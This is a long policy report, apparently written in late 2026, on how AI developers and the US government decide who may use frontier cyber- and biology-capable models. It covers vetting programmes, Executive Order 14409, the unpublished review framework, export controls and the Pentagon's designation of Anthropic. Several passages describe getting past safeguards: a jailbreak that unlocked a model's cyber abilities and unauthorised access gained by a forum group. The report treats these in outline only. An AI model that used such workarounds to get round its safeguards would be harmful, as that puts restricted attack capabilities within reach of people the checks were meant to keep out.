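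Gemini 4 Argon, Google's new frontier model, followed about four weeks later. Google gave a version without cyber guardrails to a group of Fairwind defenders and to its own internal teams, according to Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (2026). Everyone else had to wait for a version with safeguards, which went first to paying developers and subscribers to Google's most expensive consumer plan. Fairwind partners therefore got both early and fuller access, whereas Glasswing partners who upgraded to Mythos 5 got only fuller access, because Fable 5 went on sale the same day as Mythos 5.

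Google runs background checks on applicant organisations' security history and "record of ethical operations". Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* doesn't define this record or explain what would count against an applicant. Partners may use the models for tasks such as simulating attacks and analysing malware, for defence or academic research. They may give access only to their internal security teams, must track what those employees do, and may not share or resell their access.

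To apply, an organisation contacts the staff who manage its Google Cloud account. Google says it will respond to "eligible partners who meet our criteria", but it has not published the full criteria or promised to answer anyone else.

### Programmes for biology

The same problem arises in biology, where knowledge that helps design a gene therapy can also help design a dangerous virus. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program leaves the biology safeguards in place at every level, so approval for cyber work doesn't carry over to biology. In June, the company planned a version of Fable 5 for biologists that would remove the biology and chemistry safeguards but keep the cyber safeguards.

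Anthropic has moved more slowly in biology than in cybersecurity. In August it said it was setting up the programme with the US government and had enrolled the first participants, while Fable continued to block professional questions about biology and drug development. In September, *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026), by the consultancy IntuitionLabs, described the programme as invite-only, which would mean that most biologists could not apply.

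In April OpenAI introduced GPT-Rosalind, a model for biology and drug discovery, as a limited preview. Since 11 September eligible organisations worldwide have been able to get it through a trusted access programme, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026). Organisations need a business agreement with OpenAI to request it, and OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* states that a subscription alone doesn't give access. OpenAI also requires applicants to its biology programme to verify their identity, affiliation and authority to apply, and their research must fit their institution's mission.

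OpenAI also offers selected institutions a less restricted version of its services through its *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, which takes their biosafety and security controls into account. It sponsors access for outside developers who build tools against pandemics, and it offered federal agencies early access to GPT-Rosalind (Buntz, 2026, *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense, offers federal agencies early access*). Google's Fairwind covers only cybersecurity.

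OpenAI's biology programmes are for institutions, but individuals can apply for Anthropic's lowest level of cyber access with a passport and a plausible description of their work. The difference probably reflects how people work in the two fields. Independent researchers find many software flaws and can show a public record of them. Safe work with pathogens depends on a laboratory's equipment and oversight, which a lone applicant can't usually provide.

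### Vetting an organisation and vetting a person

When an AI company vets a person, it mainly confirms who they are. This makes misuse riskier for them, because the company can ban them by name and investigators can find them, but it reveals little about what they intend to do. When the company vets an organisation, it can look at a longer record, such as a registration, accreditations, past clients and a security programme. It then relies on the organisation to choose who will use the model.

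The AI company may therefore never check the person typing the requests. At Anthropic's two higher levels, the organisation may add only members of the team it named in its application. Google lets each partner choose employees from the partner's own security teams, and OpenAI lets the customer's administrator choose. Anthropic's Team plan for smaller businesses is the loosest. It gives Defense Access to every user in the organisation, including those who do no security work, because the plan can't limit access to some users.

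Because the companies rely on organisations, employment also matters more than skill. An independent researcher who has made many discoveries can't apply for Red Team Access or Daybreak Red, but a new tester at an approved firm can use either. The companies have some reason to prefer firms, which can sign contracts that make them pay for misuse, keep records of their staff's activity and discipline them. But a large firm also has more accounts for an attacker to steal, which is presumably why Anthropic caps the number of users.

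### What the companies disclose

Outsiders have particular reason to want clear criteria because the companies are also choosing customers. Fortune reported that OpenAI sees sales for defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue. Google's customers start an application with the team that manages their account. OpenAI says that a purchase alone doesn't guarantee access. That may well be true at all three companies, but their programme documents include no refusal figures, so readers can't check whether the companies ever turn down a large customer.

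The table compares what the companies disclosed about their cyber programmes in these announcements and help articles, up to early December 2026.

| | Project Glasswing (Anthropic) | Cyber Verification Program (Anthropic) | Daybreak (OpenAI) | Fairwind (Google) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may apply | Not public; Anthropic gives only its priorities | Public for each level | Public for each level | Priority groups public, full criteria not |
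| Evidence an applicant needs | Not public; "security requirements" without details | Public in detail, less so for Specialized Access | Public for individuals; general factors only for organisations | Subjects of the background check public, standards not |
| Permitted uses | Public in outline | Public | Public | Public |
| How the company weighs the evidence | Not public | Not public | Not public | Not public |
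| Names of recipients | Launch partners public, most others not | Not public | Not public for Astra's alpha testers | Some partners public |
| Number of recipients | About 200 | Not public | Not public | More than 650 |
| Number of refusals, and reasons | Not public | Not public | Not public | Not public |

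## How does the US government take part in choosing the recipients?

The companies run these programmes themselves, but US officials have influenced who gets in since April 2026. At first they objected and made requests privately. In June President Trump signed an executive order that gave them a formal role in the choice, and in August the White House completed a more detailed framework, which it decided not to publish. Much of the public information about the government's role therefore comes from journalists' anonymous sources and is less certain than the text of the order.

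### The refused expansion of Project Glasswing

Federal agencies wanted Mythos Preview, although the administration had been trying to stop using Anthropic's products. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for "all lawful purposes" because it wanted to prohibit mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon responded by labelling the company a supply-chain risk. Axios' *Scoop: White House workshops plan to bring back Anthropic* reported that agencies across the government were "clamoring" for Mythos. The NSA was already using it, and the White House was drafting guidance that would let other agencies get around the Pentagon's label.

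On 29 April the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House opposed Anthropic's proposal to give about 70 more organisations access to the model, in addition to the roughly 50 that already had it (the article also ran in Hindustan Times as *White House Opposes Anthropic’s Plan to Expand Access to Mythos Model*). Officials told the company that they opposed the plan because of security concerns. Some also worried that Anthropic did not have enough computing power to serve so many organisations without hampering the government's own use of the model.

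An administration official, also speaking anonymously, confirmed the opposition that night, according to the Bloomberg report *White House opposes Anthropic plan to expand Mythos AI technology access* (Lowenkron and Anderson, 2026). The worry about computing power has weaker support, because it comes from one of the Journal's unnamed sources and Bloomberg only repeated it.

The security concern had some basis. Bloomberg had found that a small group in a private online forum had gained unauthorised access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced its limited release. In the earlier illustration, where each recipient has a 1% chance of leaking access, going from 50 recipients to 120 would raise the chance of at least one leak from 39% to 70%.

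The concern about computing power is unrelated to whether the 70 organisations could be trusted. If it influenced the decision, the government was competing with them for a scarce service while advising on whether they should get it. A water company could then have met every security requirement and still lost its place because government agencies wanted the capacity.

Neither report mentions a legal order, so Anthropic could apparently have gone ahead. But it was fighting the administration in two court cases and trying to repair the relationship, which gave it good reason not to. On 2 June it expanded Glasswing by about 150 organisations, more than twice the number officials had opposed in April. It is unclear whether officials had dropped their objection by then or had any say in choosing the new organisations.

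### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed the order on the same day. In May he had abandoned a draft that would have given the government 90 days of access to each model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, and an early unsigned version would have made the review mandatory. The signed order cut the period to 30 days and made participation voluntary.

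In section 3 of the order, Trump gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to design the arrangement together with other officials and the developers.

1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is building counts as a covered frontier model. Agencies assess the model's cyber capabilities with a classified benchmark. The director of the NSA makes the decision, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and others.
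2. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days, under rules on confidentiality, security and intellectual property.
3. The developer works with the government to select the trusted partners that will have early access.
4. The developer releases the model more widely. The order contains no timetable for this step.

In the White House text, the 30 days come before developers' planned release of the model "to other trusted partners". The word "other" implies that the government is itself a trusted partner, and the first to get the model. News reports often describe the 30 days instead as a period before public release. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, for example, says the order asks companies to share previews with the government before models reach the public.

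The difference can add months to the public's wait. If a developer gives the government a model on 1 March and the government takes the full 30 days, partners get the model on 31 March. If the developer then gives partners a two-month head start, everyone else gets it at the end of May, rather than at the end of March as the common misreading implies. Agencies can also finish sooner, since 30 days is a maximum.

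The order gives only a purpose for choosing partners, which is to promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. It sets no criteria for partners and provides no way to apply. It also doesn't specify what happens if officials object to a company the developer wants. Formally, the developer can ignore them or leave the arrangement, because under section 3(c) nothing in section 3 authorises a mandatory licence, clearance or permit for releasing a model.

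An analysis on the legal site Just Security argues that Trump could not lawfully have created such a licence in this order, because he would have needed an existing statute, which the order does not invoke, or a new law from Congress. But the government has other ways to apply pressure, and ten days after Trump signed the order, it used export controls against Anthropic. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* (2026), a legal commentary, says participation may become nearly mandatory in practice, because a developer that stays out risks national-security scrutiny and damage to its reputation.

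Companies hoping to become partners have little protection. Under Section 5(c), a standard clause in executive orders, the order creates no right that a party could enforce against the government in court, so a security firm that officials kept off a list could not sue on the basis of the order. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that the government's role could be used against companies in conflict with the administration, Tom's Hardware reported. The White House said in its fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, that it was "not in the business of picking winners and losers", but the order gives outsiders no way to check this.

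The order's threshold also concerns only cyber capabilities. A model that could help someone design a dangerous virus but was mediocre at hacking would not be a covered frontier model. The companies' programmes for biologists therefore fall outside this part of the order, unless the model they offer passes the cyber threshold.

Section 2(c) of the order could widen access. In it Trump told the Department of Homeland Security, acting through CISA, to help get cybersecurity tools to agencies, to state and local governments, and to organisations that run critical infrastructure, for example a small bank, a local utility or a hospital in a rural area. These tools can include covered frontier models "where appropriate". Mythos Preview seemed most able to attack weakly defended networks like those of the smaller operators, and few of these organisations have software important enough to get them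 onto a company's list. But the order doesn't set aside any new money for them, and a small hospital would still need staff who could act on what the model found.

### GPT-5.6

Officials took part in a release before they had finished designing the framework. On 24 June OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that the government had asked the company to release GPT-5.6 first to a short list of trusted partners, according to an unnamed person in a syndicated report on NDTV. The list would start with 20 partners, some of whom could use the model through Amazon's cloud service, Bedrock. Altman told staff to work with the administration on its safety concerns even where OpenAI disagreed.

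According to the same report, developers did not know whom in the government to brief about a new model, how far ahead of its launch to do so, or how much detail to give. Some people in the industry hoped that the framework, due by the start of August, would settle these questions.

OpenAI confirmed the main points on 26 June, according to a Reuters article carried by TechCentral. It had shown the government its plans and the model's capabilities before the launch. At the government's request, it was limiting the preview to a small group of partners. It had shared their details with the authorities but did not name them publicly. OpenAI called the restriction a short-term step that should not become permanent, because it would keep advanced tools from developers, businesses, security professionals and partners abroad. Altman wrote on X that extensive safety testing was not a bad idea, but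 he didn't like "the idea of the government picking the customers".

On 9 July, 13 days after the preview began, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public.

OpenAI's statement is good evidence that officials asked for a limited release and knew who the partners were, but weaker evidence that officials chose them. OpenAI may have drawn up the list and sent it to the government only to inform it, or officials may have removed names. Altman's remark suggests that officials had more influence than he wanted, but he may have been objecting to where the process was heading. The National's *Trump's Anthropic and OpenAI restrictions come under fire* (2026) reported that John Coleman of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free-speech group, complained that outsiders did not know which factors officials were using.

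The preview was also too short for defenders to fix many flaws. At the rate in the earlier illustration, 15% of the remaining flaws each month, they would fix about 7% in 13 days. The delay was probably more useful for giving OpenAI and the government time to look for problems while few people were using the model.

On the day the preview began, Anthropic announced that the government would let it restore Mythos 5 to some trusted US organisations. Officials had a legal order in force for Mythos 5 and could refuse access. For GPT-5.6 they relied on a request, but OpenAI had just seen the government act against a competitor. Some OpenAI employees worried that the action against Anthropic would affect their own releases, according to the report on NDTV.

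### Gold Eagle and the dispute over approval

On 17 July CNBC reported that the administration was now dictating which companies could use the newest models. Its article, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), attributes this to two people familiar with the matter, but cites only one person for each of two more specific claims. The first is that Gold Eagle, a programme the administration had launched that week, would put the White House in charge of approving which companies get new models. The second is that future releases under Glasswing and Daybreak would need explicit government approval of the partners.

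A White House official denied this to CNBC, saying that the government does not approve private companies' releases, that companies can choose whether to take part in testing or meetings, and that they alone decide when and how widely to release a model. Choosing partners is arguably part of deciding how widely to release a model, so the statement contradicts CNBC's sources.

Other outlets repeated the story without adding evidence. Quartz (2026) and *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026, The Next Web) both attributed it to CNBC. Constantin's summary stated that the partner lists "now require government approval", but CNBC's source was describing what would happen in future.

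Gold Eagle is the AI cybersecurity clearinghouse that Trump ordered on 2 June. Section 2(d) of the order required the Treasury to form it with the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA, in voluntary collaboration with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. Its official tasks, which do not include choosing who receives AI models, are to coordinate the search for software flaws, confirm them, decide which to fix first and help distribute the patches. The clearinghouse that O'Brien and colleagues proposed would instead handle reports of dangerous abilities in AI models.

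Such a clearinghouse could help with the backlog that slowed Glasswing. If several partners scan the same open-source library, its volunteer maintainers may receive the same report several times. The clearinghouse could assign the library to one partner, discard false findings before they reach the maintainers, and prioritize the flaws that attackers are most likely to use. But it would also hold a large collection of unpatched flaws, which would be valuable to a thief. It also involves the NSA, an intelligence agency that could have its own uses for them. The order has no rule on whether an agency may keep a flaw secret to exploit it.

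The order doesn't give the clearinghouse any role in choosing who uses a model. It could still have one in practice, because whoever coordinates the search for flaws also influences which organisations need the best tool for it. This may explain how CNBC's account and the order's text can both be correct.

Later events fit a weaker form of CNBC's claim. The report cast doubt on the future of company-run programmes, but OpenAI expanded Daybreak in August and Google started Fairwind in September with more than 650 partners. Officials could hardly have examined so many organisations individually in a few weeks, although they could have agreed to broad categories. The clearest public sign of their involvement with individual recipients is that Anthropic reviews applications for the top level of its Cyber Verification Program with the government. It doesn't mention such a review for the two lower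 levels.

### The August framework

On Monday 3 August a White House official said the voluntary framework had been completed by its deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*. The order requires the benchmarking process to be classified and lets officials share their assessments with developers and researchers only "as appropriate". It does not make the framework itself classified, and many observers had expected to read it. The official said the White House would not broadcast everything that was unclassified.

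The next day White House staff went through the framework with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia. The companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, Fortune (2026) reported, but the public would not learn which models it covered, what the thresholds were or who the trusted partners would be. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) also reported that only a select group of companies would know the details.

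Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* gives the most detailed account of the contents. It is based on several unnamed people whom participants or officials had briefed on the meetings. The table compares their account with the text of the order.

| | Text of the order | Unnamed sources on the framework |
|---|---|---|
| Which models it covers | Models whose cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold | Closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national-security risks, with no clear definition of either |
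| Open-weight models | Not mentioned | Outside the framework |
| Who reviews a model | The NSA director decides whether it is covered, after consulting others | Officials from several parts of the administration |
| What developers supply | Access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners | Preferably a version as close as possible to the public one |
| How the government protects the model | Rules on confidentiality, security, insider risk and intellectual property, without details | High-security storage, limits on which employees can use it, and detailed access logs |
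| Who the trusted partners are | Developers and the government select them together | Unclear |

Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) also reported the exclusion of open models, in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, published by Politico's E&E News on 5 August. Axios' sources added that the framework explicitly rules out any reading that would restrict open models after their release. Part of the reason is practical, since nobody can select the recipients of a file that anyone can download. The government could ask to test such a model before its developer publishes the weights, but under the reported definition it would not.

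The reported definition is also vaguer than the order's. "National-security risks" could include help with biological weapons, which would extend the framework beyond cyber capabilities, or it could be shorthand for the cyber capabilities in the order. Without the text, a developer outside the August meetings cannot tell which meaning is correct or whether the framework would cover its next model. Axios' sources expected the framework to exclude many companies with less advanced systems.

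The results of testing a nearly finished version apply more directly to the product customers will use, because a developer can change a model's abilities and safeguards late in training. But a problem found in the last 30 days before release is hard to fix. By then the developer may have announced a date and lined up customers, so it will be tempted to restrict who gets the model instead of retraining it.

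The storage rules matter because a model could leak from the government too. The reported logs would help investigators find out who had used a model, and limits on employees would reduce the number of people who could copy or misuse it. Both measures do less to prevent harm from a theft of the weights, which no developer could reverse. It is unclear whether agencies receive the weights or use the model on the developer's servers.

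### Getting onto the partner list

The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that a left-right coalition was asking for its release. In mid-October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions*, an article on the legal site Lawfare, which models the framework covered, who had access to it and whether developers could share models with foreign governments.

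Companies want to be trusted partners because they would get the most advanced models before the public. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* suggests that membership may be among the most sought-after privileges in corporate America. But the administration has not published an application form or any criteria, so companies have no official way to apply. Under the order, the developer and the government choose the partners together, so a company could reasonably approach either. The developers' own programmes are easier to approach because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google publish some of their conditions.

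It is unclear whether there is a single list of recipients. The order's wording is consistent with a separate choice for each model, in which case a bank might get one developer's model early but not another's. The Information describes a programme with members, which suggests that the administration approves an organisation once for several models. A standing list would spare the government from vetting the same bank repeatedly, but a mistaken refusal would do more harm, because the company would miss every new model until someone corrected the mistake.

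The public record doesn't show which releases since August went through the framework. The many candidates include GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon. In November, Zvi's newsletter *AI #195* listed Claude Fable 5.2, two versions of GPT-6.2 and two new Google models.

Outsiders cannot tell from a staged release alone whether a model went through the framework. OpenAI first gave Astra to a limited set of organisations, and its testers included the US government, as one would expect under the framework. But OpenAI's own programme would have produced the same pattern, and so would Google's decision to give Argon to Fairwind defenders early. Outsiders would need the NSA's designation, the dates when agencies had access, or a statement from the developer that officials helped choose its partners.

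The administration has started to reconsider the government's role more broadly. On 4 October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Bessent's department also leads the clearinghouse under the June order.

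The group adopted a charter at its first meeting in mid-October and has 120 days to recommend what role the federal government should play in regulating AI, according to *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026) in the conservative outlet RedState. Its recommendations would be due around February 2027. The group has asked the president's science advisers to study risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models. If it acts on the biosecurity work, the government could start taking a formal interest in who gets the biology models too.

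So far the group has worked with companies more on their internal controls than on their customers. On 3 December its members met the six companies that had signed a voluntary White House accord in September: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire external auditors by the end of the year, and to have minimum internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The commitments CNA lists do not include publishing the framework or explaining how an organisation becomes a trusted partner.

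## What legal powers can a government use to restrict access?

The White House opposed the expansion of Glasswing in April 2026 and asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 in June, but in both cases it only made requests. Between those two requests, the government used its legal powers. On 12 June, three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company not to give either model to foreign nationals without a licence. Anthropic switched off both models for everyone that evening.

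The US government has used export controls to restrict access to an AI model, which it had never done before, according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026). The Pentagon can also refuse to buy a model and forbid its contractors to use it in defence work, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to restrict a model's sale in the EU. All of these powers can cut off supply, but only export control has let officials name the organisations that may have a model.

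### The order of 12 June

Howard Lutnick told Anthropic in a letter that it would need a licence to supply its top AI models to any foreign country or to any "foreign person" anywhere, according to Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. The requirement would cover a Canadian in Toronto, a Canadian visiting Chicago and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and set no end date for the requirement.

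His stated reason was a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). He did not explain what those services would use them for.

The immediate cause seems to have been a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated one on Fable 5, and that Anthropic refused when the administration asked it to fix the problem or withdraw the model. The partner was Amazon, also a major investor in Anthropic. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that opened the model's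 full cyber abilities. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 differ only in their safeguards, so such a workaround would have given the public the abilities Anthropic reserved for vetted partners.

Anthropic described a much smaller problem in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company said the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. This had turned up a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of attacks. Anthropic argued that if one narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, developers could release almost nothing new.

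Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify several flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic gave the same task to eight other models, including the older and weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, and all of them could write the same demonstration.

Anthropic ran that test itself and had a strong interest in the result. But the government's case is harder to assess because officials gave so little detail. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau that administers export controls, told a House committee in July that the government had acted on its own evaluation of the risk (S&P Global, 2026). When asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers have since tested both the original and improved safeguards and agree that they are extraordinarily strong. This account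 is Anthropic's, and strong safeguards can still have a gap, but the reported finding makes the order look disproportionate.

### Why everyone lost access

The order allowed US citizens and permanent residents to keep using both models. Anthropic cut them off too because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. An American bank with only American staff therefore lost access to Mythos 5, although Lutnick's order did not require it. Checking nationality would have been easier for Mythos 5 than for Fable 5 because only a small number of Glasswing partners had Mythos 5, but each partner would still have had to sort its employees by nationality.

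Lutnick's order named only the two new models, and Anthropic said all its other models stayed available. Glasswing partners that still had the older Mythos Preview could therefore keep it, wherever they were based. This is hard to reconcile with the order's aim, because Mythos Preview had fewer safeguards than Fable 5 and could already take over a simulated company network in AISI's tests.

### The approved list of 26 June

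Two weeks later Lutnick wrote to Anthropic again. He had decided that appropriate safeguards were now in place for some users, so he lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for organisations listed in an annex to the letter, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The exemption covered foreign employees of both the listed organisations and Anthropic. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Fable 5 remained subject to the original order.

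Anthropic described the recipients as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The letter is the clearest case of the government selecting recipients by legal means, but part of its effect came from Anthropic's difficulty in checking nationality. An American company that was not on the list legally needed no licence if all its staff were citizens, but Anthropic restored access only to the approved organisations.

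Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June after a review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*), and Fable 5 returned the next day. The controls had lasted 18 days. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that it said blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, though the classifier also blocked harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic also promised to give the government expanded early access to its most capable models, tell officials about serious jailbreaks, share its reports on attackers before publishing them and set aside computing power for government testing.

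The government still had a say in who received Mythos 5 after the controls ended. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to extend it to its other Glasswing partners, in the US and abroad, but said in the same announcement that it was still coordinating with officials on doing so.

### How export control works

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 is the main US law on exports of "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. Kessler's agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), applies it through a long set of regulations. A company works out whether it needs a licence in roughly this order:

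1. It checks whether the regulations cover what it is supplying. They cover goods, software and "technology", which means information needed to develop, produce or use a good or a piece of software.
2. It checks whether it is exporting the item.
3. It checks whether this export needs a licence. That usually depends on the item, the destination, the recipient and the intended use.
4. If so, it applies to BIS. The State, Defense and Energy departments also review applications.

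"Export" has a wider meaning here than in ordinary speech. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* covers both sending an item out of the United States and releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country. Lawyers call the second kind a deemed export. For example, if a chip company in California shows controlled design documents to an Indian engineer on a work visa, it has legally exported them to India. The rule exists because the engineer can take the knowledge home without shipping anything.

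BIS can also impose a licence requirement on one company by writing to it privately. These "is-informed" letters take effect immediately, without the public consultation that a new rule normally requires. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* says Commerce has used them fairly regularly to stop chip companies from supplying particular customers in China, but calls the breadth of Anthropic's letter unprecedented. Kessler told the House committee that BIS consults other departments on licences but not necessarily on these letters, and that it had no duty to consult them on Anthropic's.

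Lutnick cited two legal grounds. One is a section of the 2018 act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. The second ground fits the stated fear, but the order was broader and also applied to people such as a nurse in Norway. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, says there is no precedent for using these grounds against every foreign person regardless of country or use.

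### Is answering a query an export?

The hardest legal question is whether Anthropic exports anything when its servers answer a foreign user's question, since the user never receives the model's weights or source code.

Commerce's own guidance suggests that it does not. In a Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) opinion, an official concluded that renting out computing power over the internet was outside the regulations because the provider was not sending the customer any goods, software or technology. The provider therefore did not have to ask about customers' nationality. BIS repeated the main point in 2011, as a filing by the software industry group BSA shows. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) applied the same reasoning to people who use a program on someone else's server without downloading it. All three opinions were still on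 the BIS website when it sent Anthropic the letter.

The opinions do not entirely rule out the government's position. BIS noted in 2014 that technology might be exported in such a case even though software was not. In 2009 it warned that a provider still needs a licence if it knows that its service will directly help someone develop missiles or chemical or biological weapons in certain places. The provider in the 2009 opinion also could not see what its customers were running, whereas an AI company's own model produces the answers its customers receive.

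Rozenshtein separates three things that the government might be controlling.

- **The weights.** These fit the law best, because they are the technology itself. But hosted customers never get them, so a control on weights would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees, including some of the researchers needed to fix the jailbreak. A 2025 rule that would have listed the weights of advanced models was no longer available, because the Trump administration had dropped it.
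- **The answers.** Suppose that a model tells a foreign user how to build hacking software that is itself under export control. That answer could count as technology, and sending it could count as an export.
- **Access to the running model.** This is what Lutnick's letter restricted, and it has the weakest support in past practice.

The argument about answers could justify blocking dangerous answers, which Fable's classifiers already try to do. To justify banning harmless answers too, the government would have to show that the classifiers are too unreliable, so the legal dispute depends on how serious Amazon's jailbreak was.

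Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the access argument unconvincing. BIS explained in a 2016 rule that potential access to technology does not by itself count as a release. Commerce might reply that users can train an imitation on a model's answers. But the regulations already deal with a similar risk. Giving a foreigner inside the US the version of a program that a computer runs is not a deemed export, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

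Congress also seems to have thought that BIS lacked this power. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS control foreigners' remote use of controlled technology. The bill is not conclusive evidence, because legislators sometimes pass a law to confirm a power that an agency already claims. Together, the opinions, the 2016 rule and the bill suggest that the order was probably lawful as applied to employees who handled weights, but that its legality was doubtful as applied to ordinary users.

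A court may never decide whether export controls cover access to hosted models. Legion LegalTech, a US company whose Canadian developers had lost access to Fable 5, sued on 23 June to have the order set aside, according to The Next Web (2026). It argued that no existing export classification covers such access, as TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* reported. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which gave Legion most of what it had asked for.

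### Refusing to buy

A government can also use its power as a customer. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over surveillance and autonomous weapons led Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to designate the company a supply-chain risk in March 2026. The Pentagon then ordered all Anthropic products removed from its systems within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in Pentagon work.

Hegseth had relied on two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* describes the results.

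| | District court, Northern California | Court of Appeals, D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
| Statute | Section 3252, a defence procurement law | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Result | For Anthropic | For the Pentagon, by two judges to one |
| Main reason | The law concerns sabotage or subversion by "an adversary", which does not describe a supplier enforcing its contract terms in good faith | The law covers "any person" who might "manipulate" a product, whatever the motive |

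Both rulings can stand because the statutes define the risk differently. In California, Judge Rita Lin also found that officials had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for criticising the government. In Washington, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reported. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that a contractor's open and honest enforcement of restrictions is not the kind of risk the law covers, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. Anthropic said in September that it was considering a further appeal.

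The "manipulation" in Katsas's reasoning was Anthropic's training of Claude to refuse certain tasks, and developers use the same method to make restricted versions of models for controlled release. If the ruling stands, the Pentagon may be able to exclude any supplier whose safeguards interfere with work it considers lawful. Developers would then have a reason to offer the military fuller access than they offer anyone else.

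The designation is a weak way to control who uses a model. A hospital or bank with no defence contracts can ignore it, and a defence contractor can still use Claude in its work for other customers. It does not bar Anthropic from working with the rest of the federal government. Even the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, was using Mythos Preview in April while the designation was in force.

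### Free speech and national security

The digital-rights group EFF objects to both measures on free-speech grounds under the First Amendment. Its argument against the Pentagon is that officials may not retaliate against a company for publicly disagreeing with them. Groups with quite different politics, including the libertarian Cato Institute and the technology industry group Chamber of Progress, signed EFF's *Amicus curiae brief in support of plaintiffs motion for summary judgment* (2026).

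EFF also objects to the export order on free speech grounds. In the 1990s it fought export controls on encryption software and helped to establish that "code is speech". Courts recognised that people use software to share ideas and technical knowledge as well as to get things done. EFF argues that limits on AI models raise the same problem, particularly when one official can impose them without clear standards. It also points out that other models with similar abilities faced only the voluntary framework.

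The encryption cases are an imperfect match because they concerned people who wanted to publish their own code, while Anthropic keeps its code and weights secret and sells a service. The precedent would apply more directly to a developer that wanted to publish an open-weight model. For hosted models, the stronger claim may be that users have a right to receive the answers, which are mostly ordinary text. American courts also disagree about when the First Amendment covers computer code.

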